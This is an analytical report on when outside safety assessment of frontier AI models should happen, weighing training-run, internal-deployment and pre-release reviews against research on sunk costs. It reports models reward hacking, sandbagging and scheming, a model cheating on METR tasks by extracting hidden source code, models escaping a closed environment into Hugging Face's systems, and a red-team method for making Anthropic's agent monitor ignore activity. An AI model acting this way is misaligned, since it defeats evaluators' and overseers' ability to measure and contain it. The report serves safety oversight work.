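# When in frontier model development should independent safety assessment happen?

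## The stages of development and the case for early assessment

In an independent safety assessment of frontier AI, people who do not work for a frontier developer examine the company and its models. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train models at or near the highest level of capability. The assessors look for dangerous skills (such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks), signs that a model deceives its users, and gaps in the safeguards around it.

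Independent safety assessment has mostly come late in development, with outsiders testing models over a remote connection before release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). By the time of such a pre-deployment review, meaning outside assessment of a finished or nearly finished model shortly before public release, the developer has already paid for the training and usually has a launch date in mind. An assessment during training would reach the developer while more choices remain, but that alone does not show that it would change more of what the developer does. Assessment has to come late enough to find a problem and early enough that the developer will still act on it, and these two requirements may well conflict.

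### From plan to release

In the first stage of development, the developer decides how large a training run to attempt, secures the chips for it, and chooses the data and the model's design. Before training begins, the developer can still easily drop the project, shrink it or leave out certain data. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes how companies decide at this stage which runs deserve close testing. They consider the planned amount of computation, new algorithms, and whether the model will be a major launch. Some skip the full assessment for models below a computation threshold, except for specialised models such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. If staff expect a large jump in capability, they may work out the possible threats in advance and recommend extra safeguards, closer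 monitoring or different training data. There is no model to test yet, but an outsider could check that reasoning, the data plan and the computation figures.

Pre-training follows. In this long first stage, the model learns from a very large body of data while the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments. The developer can stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint, change the data for the rest of the run, or tighten security to prevent theft of the model during training. Many developers monitor the run with automatic tests that are easy to run, such as how well the model predicts text or how it scores on standard exams. A sharp break from the pattern of earlier models is a reason to test more thoroughly. An oddly low score is sometimes a reason too, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. An outsider could run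 similar tests on the checkpoints. However, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a benchmark result from an early-stage model may mean little before later training has taught the model to apply what it has learned.

This later training, called post-training, shapes the model's behaviour and skills. The developer trains the model on example answers and then on tasks through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If the grader is flawed, the model can learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes two ways a developer can then respond. The developer can repair the grader and restart from a checkpoint saved before the problem began, or continue training with added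 data meant to overwrite the bad behaviour. Restarting discards some finished work, while continuing keeps it but risks hiding the behaviour without removing its cause.

Apollo, an organisation that specialises in testing for scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims that its developer does not share), sorts what outsiders could examine at this stage by the kind of material involved:

- **Checkpoints.** The outsider tests intermediate versions of the model, either directly or by sending a fixed set of tests for the developer to run.
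- **Training inputs.** These include the example answers, the task environments, the graders and the records of the model's attempts.
- **The developer's decisions.** Staff keep a log of what they noticed during the run and what they did about it, and the outsider reviews the log.

A training-run assessment is an outside examination of any of these while training is under way. Apollo expects the log to be much easier to share than the training inputs, which include some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo also says it intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in arguing for them.

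Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the developer's own company, often begins well before public release. Staff use models to write code, run experiments and help train or monitor other models. At this stage, the developer still has to decide which teams may use the model, what it may do without permission, how closely software monitors it, and whether to withdraw it. Outsiders could test the monitoring, try to break out of the models' closed environments, and read the incident logs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early attempt, a month-long pilot by an independent evaluator on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

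This stage matters for timing because a model can cause harm before it is launched. Charnock and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed environment during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If outside review depends on a planned release, a model that its developer never intends to sell can also miss that review altogether.

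By the time of public release, the developer has a final checkpoint and fewer options. It can delay, release to a few trusted partners first, cap how much anyone may use the model, or add filters that block dangerous requests. It could also retrain the model, but that would now mean giving up the launch. European rules put the most weight on testing at this stage. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, describes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as calling for lighter evaluations from conception onwards and a full risk assessment immediately before the model goes on the market.

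Developers can revisit a few of these choices when they later update a model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists changes that could justify a new assessment, including web search, links to other software, and the ability to handle more text at once. A developer can also withdraw a bad update if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the model for download, because anyone may already have a copy.

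A developer can still scrap a model the day before launch, but the drawbacks of waiting that long depend on the risk. Misuse by people with few resources mostly requires wide access to the model, so the Frontier Model Forum reasons that developers can address it close to release. It treats three capabilities as more urgent: acting autonomously, deceiving evaluators, and offering something a sophisticated adversary would want to steal. All three can cause harm before release, so a late review may come after the harm has happened, even if the developer is willing to act on the findings.

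### Who counts as independent

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an assessment as any activity that measures something about a model or company, checks whether a particular claim is true, or does both. An assessment is independent when the assessors are separate from the developer, choose their own methods, reach their own conclusions, and receive the same pay whatever they find. The AI Security Institute stresses freedom from conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to examine. It does not regard independent testing as certification, because the science is too young for anyone to declare a system safe.

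Internal testing fails the first condition. Developers have able safety teams that know their own systems far better than any outsider, and those teams are often separate from the ones that build the model. But both teams share an employer and a launch schedule. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the resulting blind spots to the pace, scale and commercial pressure of the work, without assuming bad faith. The industry's Frontier Model Forum sets a slightly looser standard in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which accepts that sufficiently separate insiders can do some of the open-ended testing that outsiders usually do. Brundage and colleagues hold that an internal audit department is not independent enough to give credible assurance on its own. Their stricter standard is more useful for a question about how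 developers respond to a neutral person, someone with no stake in the result.

Paid advice is harder to separate from independent assessment, because the same firm may offer both. The Frontier Model Forum lists three jobs for outsiders: confirming a developer's own tests, probing the model by different methods, and supplementing the internal team. The first two can be independent assessment, but the third is paid help, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test that the company's staff will run and interpret. An assessor who recommends a fix can stay independent, but not if they also build it and later grade it. This is why Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between assurance and consulting.

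Assessment during training strains that boundary more than assessment at the end. An outsider who finds a broken grader in the middle of a run helps the engineers, so assessors are tempted to sell their service on that basis. Apollo Research considers the idea and doubts it, because the faults that developers most want to fix are the ones their own staff are best placed to find.

In an embedded assessment, outsiders typically work in the developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. They can still be independent if they control what their report says, though long familiarity with the developer may weaken that independence.

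### What counts as a changed decision

A decision change is a difference between what the developer did and what it would have done without the assessment. Finding or publishing a problem is not in itself a decision change. In March 2026, for example, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. The employee found that changing a single software setting made an agent's activity look as though it came from a different source, and the monitor then ignored it. METR published an account of this finding, but the assessment changed a decision only if Anthropic then did something it would not otherwise have done.

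It is hard to show that an assessment changed a developer's decision, because nobody can observe what the developer would have done without it. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety issues before release and that developers then addressed them. This is good evidence that late findings can lead to action, but weaker evidence that the testing changed the developers' decisions, because their own staff might have caught some of the same issues just as soon. Charnock and colleagues propose follow-up reports in which a developer would say which recommendations it intends to adopt and later report its progress. These would help, but the developer may have already intended to make some of those changes before the assessment.

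Independent assessment can change a developer's decisions even when it finds no problems. A developer that expects an outside assessment may strengthen its safeguards beforehand, so the assessor finds nothing wrong. Counting only the problems in published reports misses this effect.

### The argument

The case for moving assessment earlier runs as follows.

1. Adverse findings change less as a developer's commitment to a project grows.
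2. Assessment during training can find enough of what matters.
3. People act more readily on a neutral person's view when it comes early.
4. This holds under the terms of participation available to AI assessors.
5. It also holds for the kind of assessor available.

Therefore, assessment during training changes developers' decisions more than pre-deployment review does.

Premises 1 and 3 are similar, but one can hold without the other. Premise 1 is about bad news from any source, including the developer's own engineers. It rests largely on research into escalation of commitment, the tendency to continue with a failing course because of what has already been invested in it. Premise 3 is about how people receive an outsider. For example, a team might be open to changing course in the second month of a training run but still dismiss an outsider whose evidence comes from a half-trained model.

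The fourth and fifth premises are included because an effect found under one arrangement may not appear under another. Many outside assessments of AI take place by invitation, and Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to invite reviewers when they expect a good result. The record of invited reviews would then partly reflect the developers' selection. Few people are qualified to be assessors, many AI experts hold shares in the companies concerned, and an organisation that hopes for further access has a reason to be lenient.

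Court programs offer evidence on these last three premises because they have differed in how early they bring a neutral person into a lawsuit, whether they require the parties to take part, and what background the neutral person has. Researchers have measured the results, including how many cases ended by agreement.

Premise 2 is the part of the argument most disputed within the AI field. The Frontier Model Forum holds that open-ended outside tests are most valuable on models that are in use or about to be, because results from an earlier version may reflect passing features of development. Apollo Research worries that late tests could miss scheming, which may be visible midway through development but no longer visible by the final checkpoint. Both can be right, since they are concerned with different problems.

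A little arithmetic shows how much rests on the balance between finding and acting. The chance that an assessment changes a decision about a given problem is roughly the chance of finding the problem multiplied by the chance that the developer, once told, does something it would not otherwise have done. Suppose that a review just before release would find eight in ten serious problems and an assessment during training only four in ten. The early assessment then comes out ahead only if the developer is more than twice as likely to change course on an early finding as on a late one. (These figures are invented, and they treat a new filter and an abandoned training run as equal changes, which they are not.)

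When an assessor finds a fault early, the developer's own staff may have found it anyway in the remaining months of work, in which case the assessment changes only the date of the repair. This is mostly not true of late assessment. The argument for assessing early is therefore strongest for problems that appear during training, that insiders have little reason to look for, and that become much more expensive to fix later. The first premise depends on how far that growing expense makes developers irrational and how far it gives them good reasons to carry on.

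## Escalation of commitment and ordinary reasons to continue

A developer that presses on after bad news may simply have done its sums correctly. Suppose that a training run costs $400 million in all. Partway through, assessors find a problem so serious that the finished model will be worth only $100 million, perhaps because the developer can now sell it to only a few customers. If the developer still has $360 million to spend, it should stop, because finishing would mean paying $360 million for something worth $100 million. If it has only $40 million left to spend, it should finish. (These figures are invented, and they assume that a half-trained model is worth nothing.)

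The money already spent is a sunk cost, which no later choice can recover, so in either decision the developer should compare only the remaining cost with what the finished model will bring in.

| Still to spend | Value of the finished model | Result of finishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $360 million | $100 million | loss of $260 million | stop |
| $40 million | $100 million | gain of $60 million | finish |
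| $40 million | $30 million | loss of $10 million | stop |

Escalation of commitment would be paying another $40 million to finish the model worth $30 million because nobody can face writing off the $360 million already spent.

The same finding therefore stops a run early on but not later, even if nobody involved is biased. This is enough to make the first premise, that adverse findings change less as commitment grows, true for the decision to stop a run. Bias would add to the effect, but only up to a limit. With $40 million left to spend, a foolish decision to finish wastes at most $40 million of computing, provided that the finished model does not have negative value. Bias is probably most expensive around the middle of a run, when the team has spent enough to feel attached to the project and still has much of the budget left to spend.

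The sums also leave out everyone except the developer. If the $100 million model exposes other people to $200 million of expected harm, and the developer never has to pay for it, finishing the model with $40 million left to spend is profitable for the company but bad for the world. Preventing this requires liability, regulation or a developer that cares about the harm. Teaching executives about sunk costs would not help, because this is not escalation.

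Past spending can also be useful evidence. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a sceptical essay by Gwern Branwen, cites economists who point out that a larger past investment often means success is closer, while using up a budget without finishing is evidence of how much more a project will need. In *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, Desai and Chulkov reviewed theories of why companies' information systems projects run over time and budget, and arrived at two models, one of rational and one of irrational escalation. To show that bias contributes to escalation, researchers have to control for the ordinary reasons to continue.

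### What the experiments found

Barry Staw, a researcher in organisational behaviour, started this line of work with *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division would get $10 million for research, learned that it had done well or badly, and then divided another $20 million between the two. The rest made only the second decision, after reading that a predecessor had made the first. Students who had made a bad choice themselves gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups, including the students who had inherited an equally bad choice, gave the division chosen earlier between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

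A struggling division may well need more money, so giving it more is not foolish in itself. But the students who inherited the bad choice faced the same need and gave less. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, with people putting in more money to prove that they were right the first time. His experiment tested the effect of responsibility, not of sunk costs, since the company had spent the same $10 million in every version.

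Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, varied whether money had already been spent. They asked one group of students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last tenth of the money anyway. They asked another group whether to spend the company's last $1 million of research funds on starting such a project, against the same rival, and 10 of 60 said yes. The amount still to pay was about the same in both versions, so the arithmetic of the $400 million run cannot explain the gap.

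Arkes and Blumer also asked new groups how likely the plane was to succeed financially. Those who had already paid gave an average estimate of 41 in 100, compared with 34 for those who had not. The difference is modest, but it suggests that a development team that has spent most of its budget may sincerely believe an assessor's safety finding is exaggerated.

In their best-known test, they sold season tickets for a university theatre at $15, $13 or $8, assigning the prices at random. Over the first half of the season, the 18 people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets each, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. In the second half there was no clear difference. The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because the first-half gaps barely passed a one-sided statistical test and price had no significant effect over the whole season.

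Knowing about the error did not seem to protect students from it. Arkes and Blumer gave another of their questions, about two clashing ski trips, to students whose economics course had covered sunk costs that semester. These students did no better than psychology students who had never taken economics.

In the plane question, the students who had spent $10 million were also 90% finished, and either fact could have made them continue. *Too Close to Quit* (Garland and Conlon, 1998) followed up earlier work that separated the two. It found that nearness to completion strongly affected willingness to invest among experienced bank managers, advanced business students and Chinese graduate students, with no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect. If this is right, how much a developer has spent matters less than how close the team feels to the end. A cheap run in its last week might then be harder to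 stop than an expensive one in its second month, which makes the timing of an assessment more important.

### How large the effect is

Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, reviewed more than 160 studies of escalation and found strong evidence that it is associated with earlier spending of money and time. They found several causes, which *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* summarises as ranging from protecting one's image to a lack of information or alternatives, and including conflicts of interest between managers and their organisations. A manager whose career depends on a failing project has a rational reason to keep it going, even though the company would be better off without it. The head of a training run could be in the same position.

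Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 results (98 by their abstract's count) on how money already spent affects decisions. Of these, 62 came from decisions about whether to continue a project, where the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. This means that roughly two-thirds of people with sunk costs were keener to continue than the average person without them, compared with half if sunk costs had no effect.

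Roth and colleagues also found that the effect on projects was larger when a long time had passed between the first investment and the later decision. For things people had bought for their own use, such as tickets, the effect faded with time. Project decisions most resemble those about a training run, and in them delay seems to make people more stubborn. The individual results varied widely, though, so the average effect of 0.44 doesn't predict what any one company will do.

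The sunk cost effect may be stronger in software projects than in others. Wang and Keil (2007), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect overall, which was stronger when the imaginary project involved information technology. They suggest this is because it is hard to see how much of a piece of software is finished, so managers can believe for a long time that a project is 90% complete. In AI pre-training, progress is easier to see because the developer has planned the amount of computation and knows how much remains. Post-training is closer to ordinary software, because there is often one more round of examples or one more repaired grader that might fix the problem.

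### Students, scenarios and real companies

Most of these experiments asked students to make a hypothetical decision about a company they had just read about. Meyer (2012), in *Early termination of failing projects*, complains that the typical study gives people who do not manage projects a description of a simple project at one moment. Roth and colleagues found only three samples of non-students familiar with economic decisions. They also describe a computer game by Friedman and colleagues in which players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure. Most players ignored what the voyage had cost when deciding whether to keep digging.

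The treasure hunt gave people a chance to learn, which Branwen thinks is why the bias shrank. Frontier developers also get practice, since they train one model after another. But they get few chances to practice deciding whether to abandon a very expensive run because of a safety problem.

Staw's original result has not replicated well. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated his study with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants gave more money to the more promising projects. A later preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. The effect of personal responsibility is therefore weak evidence for the first premise. Many more experiments support the sunk-cost effect, though these two replications do not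 test it directly.

The best reply to the complaint about students comes from company acquisitions, where the decisions were made by experienced executives with real money and professional advisers. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions* describes a study by the finance researcher Marius Guenzel of 558 acquisitions by listed companies between 1980 and 2016. In these deals, the buyer had agreed to pay a fixed number of its own shares. Its share price then moved between announcement and completion, so the final cost depended partly on luck. Guenzel found that companies that had happened to pay more were less likely to sell the business later, although that luck should have had no bearing on the decision.

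Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that the effect is not confined to students answering questionnaires. Schoorman (1988) found that managers gave better ratings to employees they had chosen to hire. Roth and colleagues found that, among studies of continuing projects, the few that used surveys or field data reported larger effects than those that used imaginary scenarios.

Famous failed projects are much less informative. Meyer cites Amsterdam's North–South metro line, which by 2009 looked likely to cost more than twice its budget. An investigating committee found that the city council should never have approved it, but the work continued. Continuing may have been reasonable despite looking like escalation, because a half-dug tunnel can be worth finishing even if the project should never have been started.

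Some people count on past spending to keep a project going. Arkes and Blumer quote an American nuclear executive who in 1981 wanted the industry to start building new plants before its opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licences, the concrete would be in the ground and "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer treat this as sunk-cost thinking, but if the plants were nearly finished, completing them may have been the better financial choice. A frontier developer could create the same situation, deliberately or not, by spending most of a model's budget before any outside assessor arrives.

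### Stopping, delaying and repairing

The research best fits the decision to stop a run, because experimenters usually test whether people will put more money into a project. Stopping is also the most drastic response to a safety finding. Most findings call for a smaller response, for which the first premise is less secure.

A developer that delays a release loses income and some of its lead over competitors while it waits, and the size of these losses does not depend on how much it spent on training. If a month's delay would cost $20 million and avoid $50 million of expected damage to the company, the developer should wait, whether the model cost $40 million or $400 million to train. A developer could still refuse because it wants a return on the large sum it has spent. The experiments described above are little guide to how often that happens, since they did not test whether people would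 postpone something they had already finished.

Adding a safeguard lets the developer keep the model it has paid for. A developer that wants to avoid wasting $400 million has good reason to spend another $2 million on a filter that makes the model fit to sell. The same dislike of waste that keeps bad projects alive in other cases favours safety here. Restricting who may use a model has the same advantage, as when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. A late finding may therefore still change a good deal, provided the developer can fix the problem without abandoning the model.

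An exception is when the repair makes earlier work redundant. In another of Arkes and Blumer's experiments, the owner of a printing company had just spent $200,000 and could now buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. If the $200,000 had gone on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students would have bought the press, but only 43 of 81 would have if it had gone on a new press, although the bargain offered the same proportional improvement. Buying a second press would have made the first look like a waste.

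Developers face a similar choice when a model reward hacks. They can restart from an earlier checkpoint, or keep training and risk only hiding the behaviour. Continuing is sometimes better, partly because it is cheaper, but a team that hates waste will tend to choose it too often. Escalation may do the most harm to safety here, and an outsider who checked only whether the developer had "fixed the problem" would miss that harm.

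### Races, launch dates and pride

In his later work, as Meyer summarises it, Staw added sources of commitment other than money: social pressures, organisational habits and outside forces, such as governments that will not let an important company fail.

Competition is the obvious outside pressure on AI developers. If a rival is about to release a similar model, a developer loses more from a month's delay, which is an ordinary reason to hurry. The pressure exists from the first day of the project, but it affects safety repairs more as the release date approaches. A three-week repair may fit into the schedule in the second month of training, but two weeks before release it would delay the launch.

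A public launch date adds to this. Customers and partners plan around it, so missing it has a real business cost. An executive also has to explain the delay to people outside the company, and wanting to avoid that embarrassment is one of Staw's social pressures. The two reasons are hard to separate in practice because the executive will usually describe the embarrassment as a business cost.

Staff may have spent a year on the model and think of it as theirs. In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) found in two experiments that people who were responsible for a choice liked it more, and that this liking explained why they persisted with it, with no further effect of responsibility. At a frontier developer, the liking could come from belief in the mission as much as from pride. Staff who think the world is safer if their company stays ahead might see a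 long pause as dangerous in itself, and they could be right or wrong about that without any financial bias.

Nobody appears to have measured any of this inside an AI company. The most recent of the three large reviews of escalation and sunk costs covers studies up to 2013, before today's frontier developers were training large language models. Stories of companies releasing products despite internal warnings do not settle the matter, because outsiders rarely know what the company expected to gain or lose at the time. A proper test would compare a developer's responses to similar findings at different stages, using its own estimates of the remaining costs at each stage. The decision logs that Apollo Research wants to review might contain some of this data. For now, arithmetic supports the first premise for decisions to stop a run, but the claim that developers become biased rests mostly on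 analogy.

### What reduces escalation

Remedies for escalation can remove only the part of the pressure to continue that comes from bias. If a developer has $40 million left to pay on a training run and $100 million to gain from finishing it, an unbiased newcomer would also finish the run.

The oldest suggestion is to have a newcomer decide whether to continue. If people escalate to justify their own choices, someone who did not make the original choice should find it easier to stop. *Vicarious entrapment* cites three earlier studies in which removing personal responsibility had this effect. But the paper itself is about how people escalate over other people's spending, so bringing in a newcomer may not be enough. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that people who had not made the original choice, but happened to prefer it, reinvested about as much as those who had made it. Handing the decision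 to a second executive who also wanted the model would then change little.

Distance from a project only partly removes the influence of money already spent. When Arkes and Blumer presented the radar-proof plane as the project of a company called Acme, 37 of 58 students said that Acme should finish it. That is a smaller share than when students imagined themselves as the company's president, but only 2 of 37 students asked whether Acme should start such a project from nothing said yes. An outside assessor who learns how much a developer has already spent may be influenced by it too.

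Another remedy is for a developer to write down, before training starts, which test results would make it pause. At that point it has little to lose by being strict. Simonson and Staw (1992) reported that people were less committed to a failing course when they had set minimum targets beforehand, and also when they expected to be judged on how they made the decision rather than on its outcome. *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists a failed 2021 attempt to reproduce the effects of that kind of accountability. The researchers had followed the original materials as closely as they could.

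A rule to stop if the model fails a test doesn't account for the remaining cost of the run, so late in a run it may require the developer to abandon a model that is worth finishing. Executives will then want to waive the rule, and from the company's point of view they will have a good reason. The rule makes most sense when the danger falls mainly on other people, because the company's own calculations leave out that danger.

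Outside monitoring is the remedy closest to independent assessment. Kadous and Sedor (2004) found that external consultants could be an effective check on escalation. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested two recommended remedies in a working organisation, because the advice had come mainly from research on students. They found conditional support. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a bank that tried to stop its loan officers from clinging to bad loans. Some officers found ways around the new arrangements, but the bank still seems to have benefited overall.

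The same evasion could happen at an AI company. If a poor score on a checkpoint brings in outside reviewers, engineers attached to the project could run the test less often or decide that the score was only preliminary. An outside monitor that waits for the developer to report trouble depends on the people with the strongest reasons not to see it. To counter escalation, the monitor would need to choose when to test and run at least some of the tests itself.

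## What review just before release can change

In a pre-deployment review, the developer usually decides when outsiders start testing, which version of the model they see and how long they have access to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the contracts that assessors sign before they begin, which require them to keep information confidential and get written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI offers to pay assessors regardless of their findings, though some decline.

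The developer then gives the assessors access to a checkpoint. Assessors testing for dangerous skills also need a version with fewer safeguards, because they can learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to answer. Some assessors may also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can show that the model is underperforming on purpose.

METR's review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) shows how hard the testing itself can be. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a version it called "railfree", the chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. METR used software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that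 gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

Assessors depend on the developer for information as well as scores. In its review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR relied on OpenAI's statements that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the company knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR had not verified these statements. An assessor who arrives after training cannot observe it, so has to trust such statements or ask for records.

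Assessors share their early findings with the developer, which still decides whether to release the model. The developer usually summarises the findings in the system card, the safety document it publishes with the model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares companies' safety practices, notes that OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its cards. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

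### How long assessors get

One list of published testing times comes from miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, who had an AI model do the research and then spot-checked it. The list may therefore contain mistakes, but it quotes the system cards and assessors' reports. These are some of its entries from 2025 and 2026:

| Model | Release | Assessor | Time for testing |
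|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks, with access from 10 July |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AI Security Institute | under a week, with access from 22 September |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
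| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and methods of testing. METR had 20 business days between getting access to GPT-5 and the model's release, but it delivered its preliminary results on the 17th of those days. The AI Security Institute had less than a sixth of the code's 20 days for Claude Opus 4.6.

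Some developers report longer windows. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that an outside assessor had three to five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI said its longest window was more than five weeks. Neither company named its assessors, so outsiders cannot easily check these answers.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that more time lets assessors design tests for the particular model, fix faults in those tests and run them again. A longer assessment also takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. Apollo Research had only a short time to assess Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. Apollo expected that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop, and decided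 not to give any formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February anyway. Declining was probably more honest than giving a rushed verdict, but it left Anthropic with no formal finding to act on.

The European figure also covers only time for testing, not time to act on the results. OpenAI had METR's preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release, and METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its launch in 2024. Six days is far too short to retrain a large model. A testing window of 20 working days that ended the day before release would meet the European standard but leave the developer little choice except to launch or delay.

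Developers and assessors have published fewer dates for the models of late 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a review of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, but not how long it took. OpenAI announced on 7 August that government agencies and safety organisations would test GPT-6 Astra, and released the model on 3 September. Any outside testing that began after the announcement had at most 19 working days before the release.

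Anthropic declined to let the AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*. The institute had tested earlier Claude models, so an assessor's access to one model does not guarantee access to the next.

### What has changed after late reviews

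OpenAI clearly credits outside assessors with changes to an experiment it ran before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. The company wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model, so it trained a version for harmful tasks. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so the assessors instead spent several weeks reviewing the method and recommending improvements. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This is good evidence that the assessors changed how OpenAI tested the model, but it doesn't show that they changed the model or its release.

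Outsiders have also found security flaws. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and used it to learn how the system worked. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement, reports that CAISI later attacked the released system and discovered new vulnerabilities. It also describes outside testers working with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in real time. If the flaws were new to OpenAI, CAISI probably deserves credit for any repairs. But CAISI found them after the launch, even though it had started preparing beforehand.

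A developer has little reason to resist repairs like these, since they protect a product it wants to sell. It has more reason to resist delaying a release, but OpenAI did delay GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability. Under its safety policy, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first planned to offer the most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers.

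OpenAI made these large changes within a month of release, and it seems to have acted mostly on its own evidence. It did not name the experts it had consulted, and it said that testing by government agencies and safety organisations was still to come. Outsiders may have influenced the final safeguards, but they do not appear to have caused the delay.

Outsiders clearly did change the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the model's abilities before the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that, at the government's request, the company released the model on 26 June 2026 only to a small group of trusted partners. General release followed on 9 July, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In its launch announcement, OpenAI objected to this kind of government process becoming the default and said it was accepting the restriction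 as the best route to a wider release. The request therefore probably delayed access for most users by about 13 days.

METR's review came out on the same day as the limited release, but its findings are unlikely to be the reason for the restriction. METR mainly examined whether the model could automate AI research or escape human control, and its conclusions were reassuring. OpenAI linked the restriction to the government's work on cybersecurity.

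Many reviews lead to no visible change. METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk for the dangers it examined, as it had with GPT-5, and neither result gave OpenAI a reason to hold the model back. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an automated reading of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Because these conclusions are mostly favourable, they are weak evidence about whether developers ignore late warnings. Testing that would require many reviews in which outsiders found something serious and expensive to fix, and few such reviews are public.

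### Mythos Preview and the June withdrawal

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 looks like a counterexample to the first premise, that bad news has less effect as commitment grows. Anthropic had already built the model, but gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. One might have expected a company influenced by sunk costs to sell its new model as widely as possible.

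Anthropic itself decided to restrict Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. That reason does not show whether outside testers influenced the choice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the next Mythos model, which the company also restricted, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. This is the developer's own judgement of a successor, so it is only indirect evidence of how dangerous Mythos Preview was.

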